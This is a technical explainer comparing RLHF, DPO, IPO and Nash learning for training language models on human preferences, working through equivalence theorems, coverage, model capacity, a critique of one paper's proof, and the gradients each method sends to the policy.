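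Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a small PaLM 2 reward model and a single prompt about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer over a GPT-3.5 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the annotators' choice in around 70% of test comparisons when it was trained on pairs, but it did worse than chance when it was trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer.

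Splitting full rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids this problem because 60% of the rankings place any popular response above any unpopular one. Splitting a single choice into pairs of the winner and each loser does not avoid it, because in the example with three responses, the unpopular one would beat each popular one in 40% of cases and lose to it in 30%.

### Limited attention

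Annotators may also agree on what is better but fail to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × difference in considered reward

The considered reward is what a person would assign after weighing everything relevant. Attention varies from pair to pair because a spelling mistake is easier to see than a subtle factual error. The default covers influences such as presentation order. If attention is the same for every pair and the defaults are zero, the formula only rescales the reward, and β can absorb the change. If attention varies, the log-odds generally do not sum to zero around a cycle of comparisons, so no single reward fits them.

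In Xing's example, A, B and C have considered rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, so A beats each of the others 59.9% of the time and B beats C 88.1% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward ranks B above A. This happens because annotators easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing that A is better than C.

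These win rates are almost the same as in the two-group case, where people really did disagree. A developer who saw only the comparisons could not tell whether to look for a compromise or to give annotators more time. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any reward function is compatible with any set of win rates, so more labels of the same kind cannot settle the question. Response times might help. In a separate experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried about 0.0001 bits of information on the size of the difference, while each response time carried 0.035 bits.

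Xing measured how far real preferences depart from a single reward, using 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, though counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence (p = 0.06). The best single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. Because the votes cover many prompts, they measure how well scores describe whole models. Disagreement over the answers to one controversial prompt could be much larger, and averaging over prompts would hide it.

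### Average win rate as the reward

Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preference probabilities directly. Their general objective is

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the standard objective of RLHF and DPO. This equivalence relies on the Bradley-Terry model. IPO leaves the probability as it is, so the optimal policy is

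π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(W(y)/β)

where W(y) is the average win rate of y against μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with W as the reward, taking μ to be the reference policy. The optimal reward is thus the average win rate itself, which is well defined whether or not preferences are consistent.

Like DPO, IPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss for a preference pair is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If a beats b with probability p, the expected loss for the pair is

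p(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at h = (p − ½)/β. DPO's optimum for the same pair is log(p/(1 − p))/β. When both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the best fit over all pairs is a least-squares problem, and its solution is a log-ratio of W(y)/β plus a constant.

When a pair has a single label, p = 1, and IPO's target is 1/(2β), while DPO's is infinite. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this as one motive for IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, since DPO can drift towards a policy that always gives the same response.

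In the two-group example, the win rates against the reference policy are 0.58 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.36 for C, counting a tie as half a win. With β = 0.1, the IPO policy is about (0.19, 0.76, 0.05), so it still favours B. IPO does not assume that preferences fit a single reward, but its win rates depend on the opponents, so a different μ could change the order.

IPO also discards the sizes of reward differences. A response that beats its opponents 99.9% of the time has an IPO reward only 0.009 higher than one that wins 99% of the time, while their log-odds differ by 2.3. Maximizing average reward and maximizing win rate can also favor different policies, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues take three responses with rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and allow only policies that produce the first twice as often as the second. Producing only the first two gives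 the highest average reward, 0.732, but always producing the third, with a reward of 0.693, beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but does not keep each probability close to its reference value.

### An equilibrium policy

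Nash learning replaces the fixed opponents with the strongest possible ones. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose response people prefer wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a "von Neumann winner".

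In the 80% cycle, the equilibrium picks each response a third of the time, because any uneven mix would usually lose to one of the responses. In the two-group example, it always picks A, which beats both others. It also picks the best response in Xing's example, because every majority there is correct. These results don't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, as long as the estimated probabilities are accurate.

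With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(W_π(y)/β)

where W_π(y) is the average win rate of y against the policy π itself. This is the IPO formula with the fixed policy μ replaced by the policy being trained, so the reward of a response changes as the policy does. In the two-group example with β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about (0.50, 0.40, 0.09). C's probability is so low that B gains little from beating it.

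The formula also explains the link with online IPO, which samples its pairs from the current policy. Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as approximating the equilibrium by self-play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method equivalent to online IPO converges, but also identifies a possible instability and modifies the algorithm to address it. Munos and colleagues use a different fix, making the opponent a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In theory, when the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to their policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)).

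They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best blend beat RLHF 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for training against the fixed starting model. The last result suggests that a policy learns little from a weak, fixed opponent once it wins nearly every comparison. They caution that the experiment does not establish an advantage over RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models and they did little tuning.

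Nash learning does not give each response a stable score, so developers cannot use its output to filter data or to compare responses scored at different times. Without a KL penalty, a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, even if the other 49% strongly dislike it. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, preferences form a cycle, and a tiny change in the mix of annotators switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another, while the equilibrium changes smoothly. But they compare the equilibrium with RLHF without a KL penalty. With the penalty, RLHF's optimal policy also changes smoothly.

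### Models that read both responses

Nash learning requires a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. The model can score each pair separately, so the optimal model returns the true win rate for every pair. This optimum does not depend on how often each pair appears. The model can represent cyclic preferences, groups whose members disagree, and the effects of attention on people's choices.

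Munos and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to choose between two answers, then fine-tuning it on human choices. Models that write out their judgements are often called generative reward models.

Scoring 64 responses takes 64 evaluations with an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair with a preference model takes 2,016. The preference model's prediction may also change when the two responses swap places, so developers have to enforce consistency or average the predictions from both orders. If annotators overlook A's advantage over C, even a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce that mistake.

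Policy training still needs one number for each sampled response, usually its win rate against some opponent. Developers therefore have to choose the opponents, as in IPO or Nash learning. A general preference model removes the error from fitting a single reward, but it does not determine how to turn conflicting comparisons into a training signal.

### What this means for RLHF and DPO

RLHF and DPO both give each response a single score and minimise the same pairwise loss, so in the ideal case they reach the same policy even when that model is misspecified. Only RLHF has a separate reward model, which developers can replace with a preference model or refit to new comparisons. Refitting it to responses from a newer policy can change the rewards even if nobody's preferences have changed, so Munos and colleagues expect a reward model to need complete retraining at each round. A preference model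 could keep its earlier data.

DPO has no such component. The mix of pairs in the dataset directly shapes the policy, and the available fixes are to change the loss, as IPO does, or to collect new pairs from the current policy. Datasets also usually contain only one pair per prompt, which cannot reveal a cycle. The conflict instead appears when the network generalises between prompts, where it is much harder to detect.

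A single reward can still produce the policy developers want, namely that policy's implicit reward. In the 80% cycle with β = 1, implicit rewards of 0.511, 0.105 and −0.405 give the equilibrium policy of one third each. These rewards imply that A beats C 71% of the time, but A actually loses to C 80% of the time, so no fit to the comparisons would find them.

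## When RLHF and DPO have the same optimum

In the three-response example, RLHF and DPO both end at the policy (0.421, 0.316, 0.263). This agreement relies on five premises, and real training rarely satisfies all of them:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The data cover every response that matters and give the true win rate for each pair, not a single label.
- The policy class, meaning the set of policies the network can represent, contains the target policy.
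- The reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

If only the Bradley-Terry premise fails, as with cyclic preferences, the two methods still agree. Failures of the other four can separate them.

### The equivalence theorems

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves two versions of the equivalence. Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy. It assumes that the reward model can represent the log-probability function, log π(y), of every policy the language model can represent, and no other functions. RLHF fits a reward model with the pairwise loss, then trains a policy to maximise the average reward plus the policy's entropy. The direct method uses log π(y) as the reward in the pairwise loss and fits the policy itself. According to the theorem, the two methods have the same set of optimal policies.

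Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so every best-fitting reward is the log-probability function of some best-fitting policy, π̂. As in preference matching, RLHF's second stage gives a policy proportional to exp(r(y)). Since r(y) = log π̂(y), exp(r(y)) equals π̂(y), which already sums to 1, so reinforcement learning returns π̂. In the example, π̂ is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143), and the second stage leaves it unchanged.

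Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy, with β = 1. The DPO optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) π̂(y), which gives (0.421, 0.316, 0.263) in the example. RLHF has the same optimum, because its reward is log π̂(y) and its KL penalty contributes the factor π_ref(y).

In this theorem, the two methods no longer optimize over the same set of functions. Reward modeling uses functions of the form log π(y), while DPO uses functions of the form log π(y) − log π_ref(y), with π in the policy class in both cases. The theorem therefore also assumes that both sets contain the unrestricted optimum. If either set excludes it, the two methods can reach different optima.

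*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by comparing the reward class with the implicit rewards, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), that the policy class can express. If these sets are the same up to added constants, RLHF and DPO perform equally well even when neither set contains the true reward. The best-fitting reward is then the DPO policy's implicit reward, and optimizing it gives the DPO policy, because every policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward.

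None of these arguments depends on which pairs annotators compared. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* shows only that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optimal policies. When the data leave many policies tied for optimal, the two methods may pick different ones. The paper's experiments show a gap between them.

### Single labels and collapsing probabilities

With one label per pair, the loss pushes the margin towards infinity in both a reward model and DPO, but the effects on the policy differ. In DPO, a chosen response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), cannot exceed log(1/π_ref), because no probability can exceed 1. A rejected response's log-ratio has no lower limit, so a very large margin comes mostly from driving that response's probability towards zero. The loss falls even if the chosen response also becomes less likely, provided that the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

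Suppose the only label in the example is that A beat B. A policy that gives A a probability of 10⁻⁴, B a probability of 10⁻¹² and C nearly all the rest has a margin of 18.8 and a DPO loss below 10⁻⁸, even though no label compares C with another response. RLHF would reach this policy only if the reward model scored C about 8.3 above A. A reward model can lower B's score without changing C's, but when a policy lowers the probabilities of A and B, the total probability of the other responses must rise.

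Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, list several studies of this collapse, including a 2024 paper by Fisch and colleagues in which the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell rapidly towards zero. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a 770-million-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger language model to compare the trained model's summaries with those of the starting policy. With DPO, the summaries were best after about 2,000 training steps and then became much worse. With IPO's squared loss, they improved at a similar rate and stayed good.

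By the end of training, the difference in log-ratios between chosen and rejected responses averaged 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The DPO run used a β of 0.1, so its margin was 7.3. This implies that the chosen response would win 99.93% of the time, which is more confidence than a single label can justify.

The theorem connects the collapse to the curvature of the loss. For a policy π whose loss exceeds the minimum by a small amount ε, the bound on KL(π* ‖ π) grows like √(Cε/c), where C measures coverage and c is the curvature. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.00066 at 7.3, so at large margins the bound allows a large error in the policy even when the excess loss is tiny. The squared loss has the same curvature at every margin.

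RLHF can have this problem too, because its reward model also uses the logistic loss. But its second stage penalizes the policy's distance from the reference, measured on the policy's own samples, so a reward model with finite scores can shift the policy only a limited distance. The DPO loss has no such penalty.

### Responses that nobody compared

For the coverage constant C in that bound, Agarwal and colleagues require that every reward function in the class have a mean squared error on the target policy's responses at most C times its error on responses in the data. This holds if no response is more than C times as likely under the target policy as in the data.

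If the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair, that ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. In the example, its largest value is 2.1, for A. This value rises as β falls, up to a limit of 5, because A makes up a fifth of the data. For an excellent answer that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts, the limit is a million. A small β therefore requires more of an offline dataset.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when coverage is incomplete, the policies that fit the covered comparisons perfectly can include one whose KL-penalised objective is minus infinity. This holds for both DPO and IPO.

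Suppose we add a gibberish string C to the example. The reference policy produces C once in a million attempts and splits the remaining probability between A and B, 0.4 to 0.6. Annotators compare only A with B, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). Moving half of A's probability and half of B's to C therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If C's true reward is 0, this move lowers the RLHF objective from 1.03 to −5.70, and the drop grows without limit as the reference probability of C goes to zero.

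For RLHF to end at the same policy, its reward model would have to score C at about 14.8, compared with 1.4 for A. The two methods still have the same set of optima here, as the theorem requires. But DPO can move through that set without increasing its loss, while RLHF reaches the bad policies only if its reward model is very bad.

*The Importance of Online Data* concludes that DPO needs coverage of all responses, whereas Agarwal and colleagues require coverage only in proportion to the target policy. These conditions differ less than they seem to, because a language model gives every text some probability. Data that omit a response therefore fail the milder condition too, unless the model's structure lets it infer that response's reward from the others.

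Developers can improve coverage by collecting new comparisons of responses from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO repeated with new comparisons each round. Each round improves the coverage for the next, and once the policy is close enough to the target, one last round reaches the desired precision regardless of the original coverage. Most of the labels go into the first and last batches. The paper also gives a two-round version in which half of every batch comes from a distribution chosen to cover the model's features evenly. These methods keep DPO's loss but lose the convenience of a fixed dataset.

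### Models that cannot represent the optimum

Even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO can differ if one of the networks is too limited. Shi and colleagues judge each method by the true KL-penalised objective, and assume that the reference policy generates the pairs for RLHF and ordinary DPO. They also consider online DPO, which samples new pairs during training.

| True reward in the reward class? | Target in the policy class? | Result |
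|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the target |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the target; RLHF may not |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class is larger than the other | Either can win |

To reproduce the second row, suppose the policy class contains only (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). With the example's true rewards, the first policy has the higher objective, 0.531 against 0.510, so RLHF selects it. But the average DPO loss over the 45 comparisons is 0.694 for the first policy and 0.669 for the second, so DPO selects the second. The first policy makes C much too rare. This lowers the objective only slightly, because the policy seldom produces C, but two-thirds of the comparisons involve C, and all of them count toward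 the DPO loss.

In the third row, the reward model must give A and B the same reward. Its best fit is ln 2.75, about 1.012, for both, with C at 0. RLHF then produces the policy (0.293, 0.440, 0.267), with an objective of 0.598. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the target, which has an objective of 0.642.

Shi and colleagues reduce the comparison of RLHF and DPO to a comparison of two rewards, because RLHF returns the best available policy for its fitted reward and DPO returns the best policy for its implicit reward. The errors that matter are those in reward differences between responses that the final policy produces. Online DPO can help because it fits the reward on such responses. However, they give a case in which only the policy class is too weak and online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

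They tested the theory with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy class by freezing half of the policy's layers, and the reward class by training only the reward model's last layers. The results matched the table when they restricted one network at a time. When they restricted both, a gap remained, which they attribute to a reward model that was too weak.

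The premise of equal classes often fails in practice. Ouyang and colleagues paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a policy of 175 billion parameters. That could favour DPO, but a reward can also be much simpler than the policy that maximises it. A reward model scores a finished text. A policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so the probability of that token must reflect every possible continuation. For a first token t, the policy needs

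β log( average of exp(r(text)/β) over texts that π_ref continues from t )

This quantity mixes the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, and it can be complicated even when r is simple.

### How much data each method needs

Shi and colleagues show how this difference affects estimation error. In their task, a policy writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. The policy's preference for the first token also depends on the value of what follows, which can involve all d features. From n comparisons, a reward model with a penalty that favours sparse solutions has an error of order √(k log d / n) or better, ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy's error is at least of order d/n.

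With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 92, so the reward model needs hundreds of samples where the policy needs tens of thousands. At the stated rates, this advantage ends at about a million comparisons, because d/n falls faster than √(k log d / n) as n grows. A slower estimation method that limits the number of features directly achieves k log d / n, which removes the crossover. The construction also favours reward learning by making the true reward sparse and giving the reward model a matching penalty that ordinary reward training does not include. In the paper's small language-model experiment, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

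Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods in a more general setting. They assume that Bradley-Terry holds, that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that the log-probabilities of the policy are a weighted sum of d_P features plus a constant. They measure how much average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. This measure ignores the KL penalty, so both methods carry a bias that grows with β. On top of that bias, the errors are of the order

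RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn)

With 100 features on each side and β = 0.1, both expressions equal 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. At 1,000 comparisons they are 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO, and at 100,000 they are 0.032 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot.

The equivalence result casts doubt on that conclusion when both sides use the same features. If the reference policy belongs to the policy class and limits on parameter size do not matter, DPO's implicit rewards are exactly the rewards the reward model can express. At the same β, the two methods then return the same policy from the same comparisons. That policy's error cannot follow two different rates, so the difference in rates must come from the analysis rather than the methods.

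The comparison is more informative when the features differ. Nika and colleagues find that the best β for DPO's bound is of order √(d_P/n), which makes the bound √(d_P/n). RLHF then has the advantage if the reward needs fewer features than the policy, which they argue is more likely in tasks with many steps. RLHF also makes β easier to choose in practice, because the same reward model can be used for every value, whereas DPO requires training a new policy for each one.

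If the best weighted sum of the features still differs from the true reward by up to ε, RLHF's bound gains a term of 2ε that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is at most 2ε but also shrinks in proportion to β, so a developer with plenty of data can make it small by lowering β. This matches the case in which Shi and colleagues find DPO better, where the reward class is weak and the policy class is strong.

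Nika and colleagues also drop the assumption of exact optimisation. With n comparisons, each step of gradient descent multiplies their bound on the reward model's error by 1 − 1/n and their bound for DPO by 1 − β/n. For 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the reward model's bound falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps, and DPO's about every 100,000. These are guarantees for simple models, and actual training may be much faster. Inexact optimisation also had an effect in experiments by Shi and colleagues. With a perfect reward model and an unrestricted policy, RLHF and online DPO should agree, but RLHF did better, and its lead grew as they raised the scale of the reward from 0.4 to 4.

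### A reference policy that favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a sixth premise. Their Theorem 3.5 states that the methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every preference pair,

log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β

The condition requires RLHF's optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, according to the paper, RLHF converges to a policy that gives the rejected response the higher probability, while DPO moves toward a different policy.

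We can test this claim on the running example by changing the reference policy to (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), so that its odds of producing A against C are 1 to 16. People still prefer A to C at odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1, the left-hand side of the condition is −ln 16 ≈ −2.77 and the right-hand side is −ln 4 ≈ −1.39, so the condition fails. RLHF's optimum is (0.154, 0.231, 0.615), which favours C over A by 4 to 1.

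DPO has the same optimum. A beats C in 80% of comparisons, so the expected loss for the pair is lowest when the margin is ln 4. The margin is the policy's log-odds of A against C minus the reference policy's, so the policy's log-odds must be ln 4 − ln 16 = −ln 4. The policy is then four times as likely to produce C as A, as in RLHF. The other two pairs work the same way. The theorem is wrong for data that give true win rates, and the reference policy's odds don't affect the equivalence.

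The error is in the half of the proof that deals with violations of the condition. Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's optimum, raise the odds of the chosen response slightly, and show that the DPO loss falls. But their calculation omits the comparisons that this response loses. In the example, raising the margin from 1.386 to 1.586 reduces the loss by 0.037 on each comparison that A wins, but increases it by 0.163 on each one that C wins. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these changes raise the loss by 0.003.

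If A did win every comparison, DPO would push the odds up without limit, as the paper describes, but it would do so for any reference policy, including one that already favoured A. The other half of the proof, which shows that the methods agree when the condition holds, uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities and so assumes that the rejected response sometimes wins. The two halves therefore make different assumptions about the data. An appendix to the paper even gives the same formula for DPO's optimal odds as for RLHF's.

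Yang and colleagues have a better objection to the target itself, similar to the argument for preference matching. People prefer A to C by 4 to 1, but both RLHF and DPO produce a policy that is four times as likely to choose C as A. A developer who dislikes this result can lower β. In the example, A and C become equally likely at β = 0.5, and A is more likely at any smaller value.

They report that 45.5% of the preference pairs in a public dataset violate their condition, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The log-odds between two long texts have a standard deviation of 46.7 in this dataset, and part of that variation comes from length and wording, so the 45.5% figure does not show that the reference policy has bad preferences in nearly half of cases. The reported reward differences average 0.20 after dividing by β, or 0.02 before. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference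 of 0.02 corresponds to a win rate of 50.5%, which is implausibly low for a preference dataset, so the rewards were probably not on the log-odds scale that the condition requires.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-probability for chosen responses than for rejected ones, with a weight of γ. They derive a loss like DPO's, except that it subtracts an amount from the margin before applying σ:

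γ (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected))

According to their formula, γ = 0.065 would make A and C equally likely in the example. But the loss also subtracts this amount in the 20% of comparisons that C wins, so the odds of A against C reach only 0.77 to 1. Making them equal takes a γ of about 0.078. The formula cannot be used as written for long responses. If the tokens of a 300-token response have an average probability of one half, 1/π_ref is about 10⁹⁰, so the experiments presumably rescaled the probabilities.

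| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

These gains are modest, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the 90% confidence intervals of CPO and SimPO overlap. CPO did much better than DPO when the reference policy was deliberately bad. Yang and colleagues trained the reference on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and used the rest for preference training. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. This is good evidence that a poor reference policy harms DPO and that a loss with a different target can repair some of the damage. The comparisons include no policy trained with RLHF, so they don't show whether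 RLHF would suffer in the same way, as it should if the two methods have the same optimum.

Yang and colleagues also propose a variant with a hard constraint, which requires every chosen response to be more likely than its rejected partner by a minimum margin. They have not tested it on a language model. No policy can satisfy the constraint if A beats C in one comparison in the data and C beats A in another.

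## The update each method sends to the policy

RLHF and DPO can have the same optimum but take different paths to it, and developers usually stop training before either method reaches it. The path depends on the learning signal, which is the weight that a training step puts on raising or lowering the probability of each response.

### The RLHF gradient

A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each of the policy's parameters. So ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. RLHF training moves the parameters a small distance along the gradient of its objective:

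J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

The parameters affect J through the probabilities outside the brackets and through log π(y) inside them. The inside part contributes −β Σ π(y) ∇log π(y). Since π ∇log π = ∇π, this is −β times the gradient of Σ π(y), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Only the outside part remains:

∇J = average over y from π of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] ∇log π(y)

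The bracket is RLHF's learning signal. Substituting r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, the reward that makes π* optimal, cancels the reference policy:

signal(y) = β log(π*(y)/π(y)) + β log Z

RLHF therefore raises the probability of responses that the target policy produces more often than the current policy does, relative to the rest. The term β log Z is the same for every response, so adding it to the signal does not change the average update, again because Σ ∇π(y) = 0. In the running example with β = 1, the signals for A, B and C start at 1.386, 0.693 and 0. At the target they are all 0.642, so the average update is zero. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the same weight from the other form of the objective, a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*).

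### Both gradients over pairs

Since constants drop out, only differences between signals matter. Let a and b be two independent samples from the current policy, and let m(a, b) be the policy's margin between them. The difference between their signals is r(a) − r(b) − m(a, b), and the gradient becomes

∇J = ½ × average over a, b from π of [(r(a) − r(b)) − m(a, b)] (∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b))

Multiplying out the product of the two differences confirms this. Two of the four terms each average to ∇J, so the formula needs the factor of 1/2. The other two each multiply one response's signal by the other response's ∇log π, and they average to zero.

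The DPO gradient has the same shape. If people prefer a to b with probability p, the slope of the pairwise loss is σ(m) − p. In DPO the margin m is β times a difference of log-ratios, so its gradient is β(∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b)). Training moves against the slope, which gives the update

−∇L = average over data pairs of β [p(a beats b) − σ(m(a, b))] (∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b))

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) writes the two gradients in this form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both bracketed terms are zero when the margin equals the reward difference.

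Away from that point the updates differ. RLHF compares log-odds, which have no upper limit, while DPO compares two probabilities, which can differ by at most 1. RLHF averages over pairs that the current policy would produce, so the mix changes during training, while DPO averages over the fixed mix of pairs in its dataset. A reward model can also score any response the policy produces, though the score's accuracy depends on how well the model generalises, whereas DPO has labels only for the pairs in its dataset.

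### One step from the reference policy

The running example shows how much this matters at the start. Suppose the policy has one free parameter per response, and the probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Then ∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b) simply raises a's parameter and lowers b's by the same amount. At the reference policy all margins are zero. With β = 1, each pair contributes its weight times its bracket:

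| Pair | RLHF: weight × reward difference | DPO: weight × (preference probability − ½) |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.06 × 0.693 = 0.042 | ⅓ × 0.167 = 0.056 |
| A over C | 0.10 × 1.386 = 0.139 | ⅓ × 0.300 = 0.100 |
| B over C | 0.15 × 0.693 = 0.104 | ⅓ × 0.167 = 0.056 |

RLHF weights each pair by π(a)π(b), because the pair can come up in either order and the formula includes a factor of one half. DPO weights each pair by a third, because annotators compared the three pairs equally often. Adding up the contributions and taking a step of size 1 gives the following.

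| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in parameter, RLHF | 0.180 | 0.062 | −0.243 |
| Change in parameter, DPO | 0.156 | 0 | −0.156 |
| Policy after the RLHF step | 0.252 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| Policy after the DPO step | 0.243 | 0.312 | 0.445 |
| Shared optimum | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The overall sizes of the updates mean little, since developers choose the step size. DPO doesn't change B's parameter, because B's win over C cancels its loss to A. In RLHF, the policy produces C more often than A, so B's advantage over C counts for more than its disadvantage against A. The first step raises B's probability above its final value, and later steps bring it back down.

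*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO's signal for a single response as its true win rate minus the win rate that the current policy implies, weighted by how often the response appears in the data. B wins half of its comparisons, and the reference policy implies half, so the signal is zero. The paper's theorem states that such a response keeps its probability, as does any response missing from the data. This holds for B's parameter, but B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.312 because C's falls and the probabilities must sum to 1.

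Most of the difference in direction between the RLHF and DPO updates comes from the choice of pairs. If DPO's pairs were sampled from the current policy, its first step would be (0.080, 0.030, −0.110), almost exactly proportional to RLHF's.

The coefficient β also affects the two updates differently. At the reference policy the KL term is zero, so RLHF's first step is the same for every β. DPO's first step is proportional to β, so at β = 0.1 it would be a tenth as large as at β = 1. In DPO, β both scales the update and sets how wide the gap in log-probabilities must become before the update fades. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) sets out to separate these two roles.

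### Large reward differences

Another pair, D and E, has a reward difference of 6, so people prefer D 99.75% of the time. The two brackets change very differently as the margin grows towards 6.

| Margin so far | RLHF bracket | DPO bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.004 |

Halfway to the target, RLHF's bracket has halved and DPO's has shrunk by a factor of 11. DPO's shrinks faster because σ saturates. When σ is close to 1, a large error in the margin is only a tiny error in probability. Saturation also makes DPO's brackets more even at the start of training. The bracket for D and E is 4.3 times the bracket for A and C in RLHF, but only 1.7 times in DPO. A reward model that wrongly gives some response a huge score will therefore distort RLHF's update far more than a wrong label distorts DPO's.

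The table exaggerates RLHF's advantage because it leaves out how often each pair comes up. Suppose D and E are the only two responses and start out equally likely, with β = 1. At a margin of 3, the policy produces E less than 5% of the time, so few sampled pairs contain both. Multiplying the weights by the frequency of such pairs gives average RLHF updates of 1.5, 0.136 and 0.007 at the three margins, against 0.498, 0.045 and 0.004 for DPO on a fixed dataset. RLHF's update also fades as the margin grows, but mainly because the policy rarely samples both responses.

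Feng and colleagues use this relationship to choose better pairs for annotators. When the margin z is close to the true reward difference z*, σ(z*) − σ(z) is approximately σ′(z)(z* − z), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. If each pair were sampled in proportion to 1/σ′(z), which favours lopsided pairs, the DPO update would match RLHF's up to a constant. Their method, PILAF, does this by mixing ordinary pairs sampled from the current policy with pairs in which one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards its own implicit reward and the other from a version tilted away from it.

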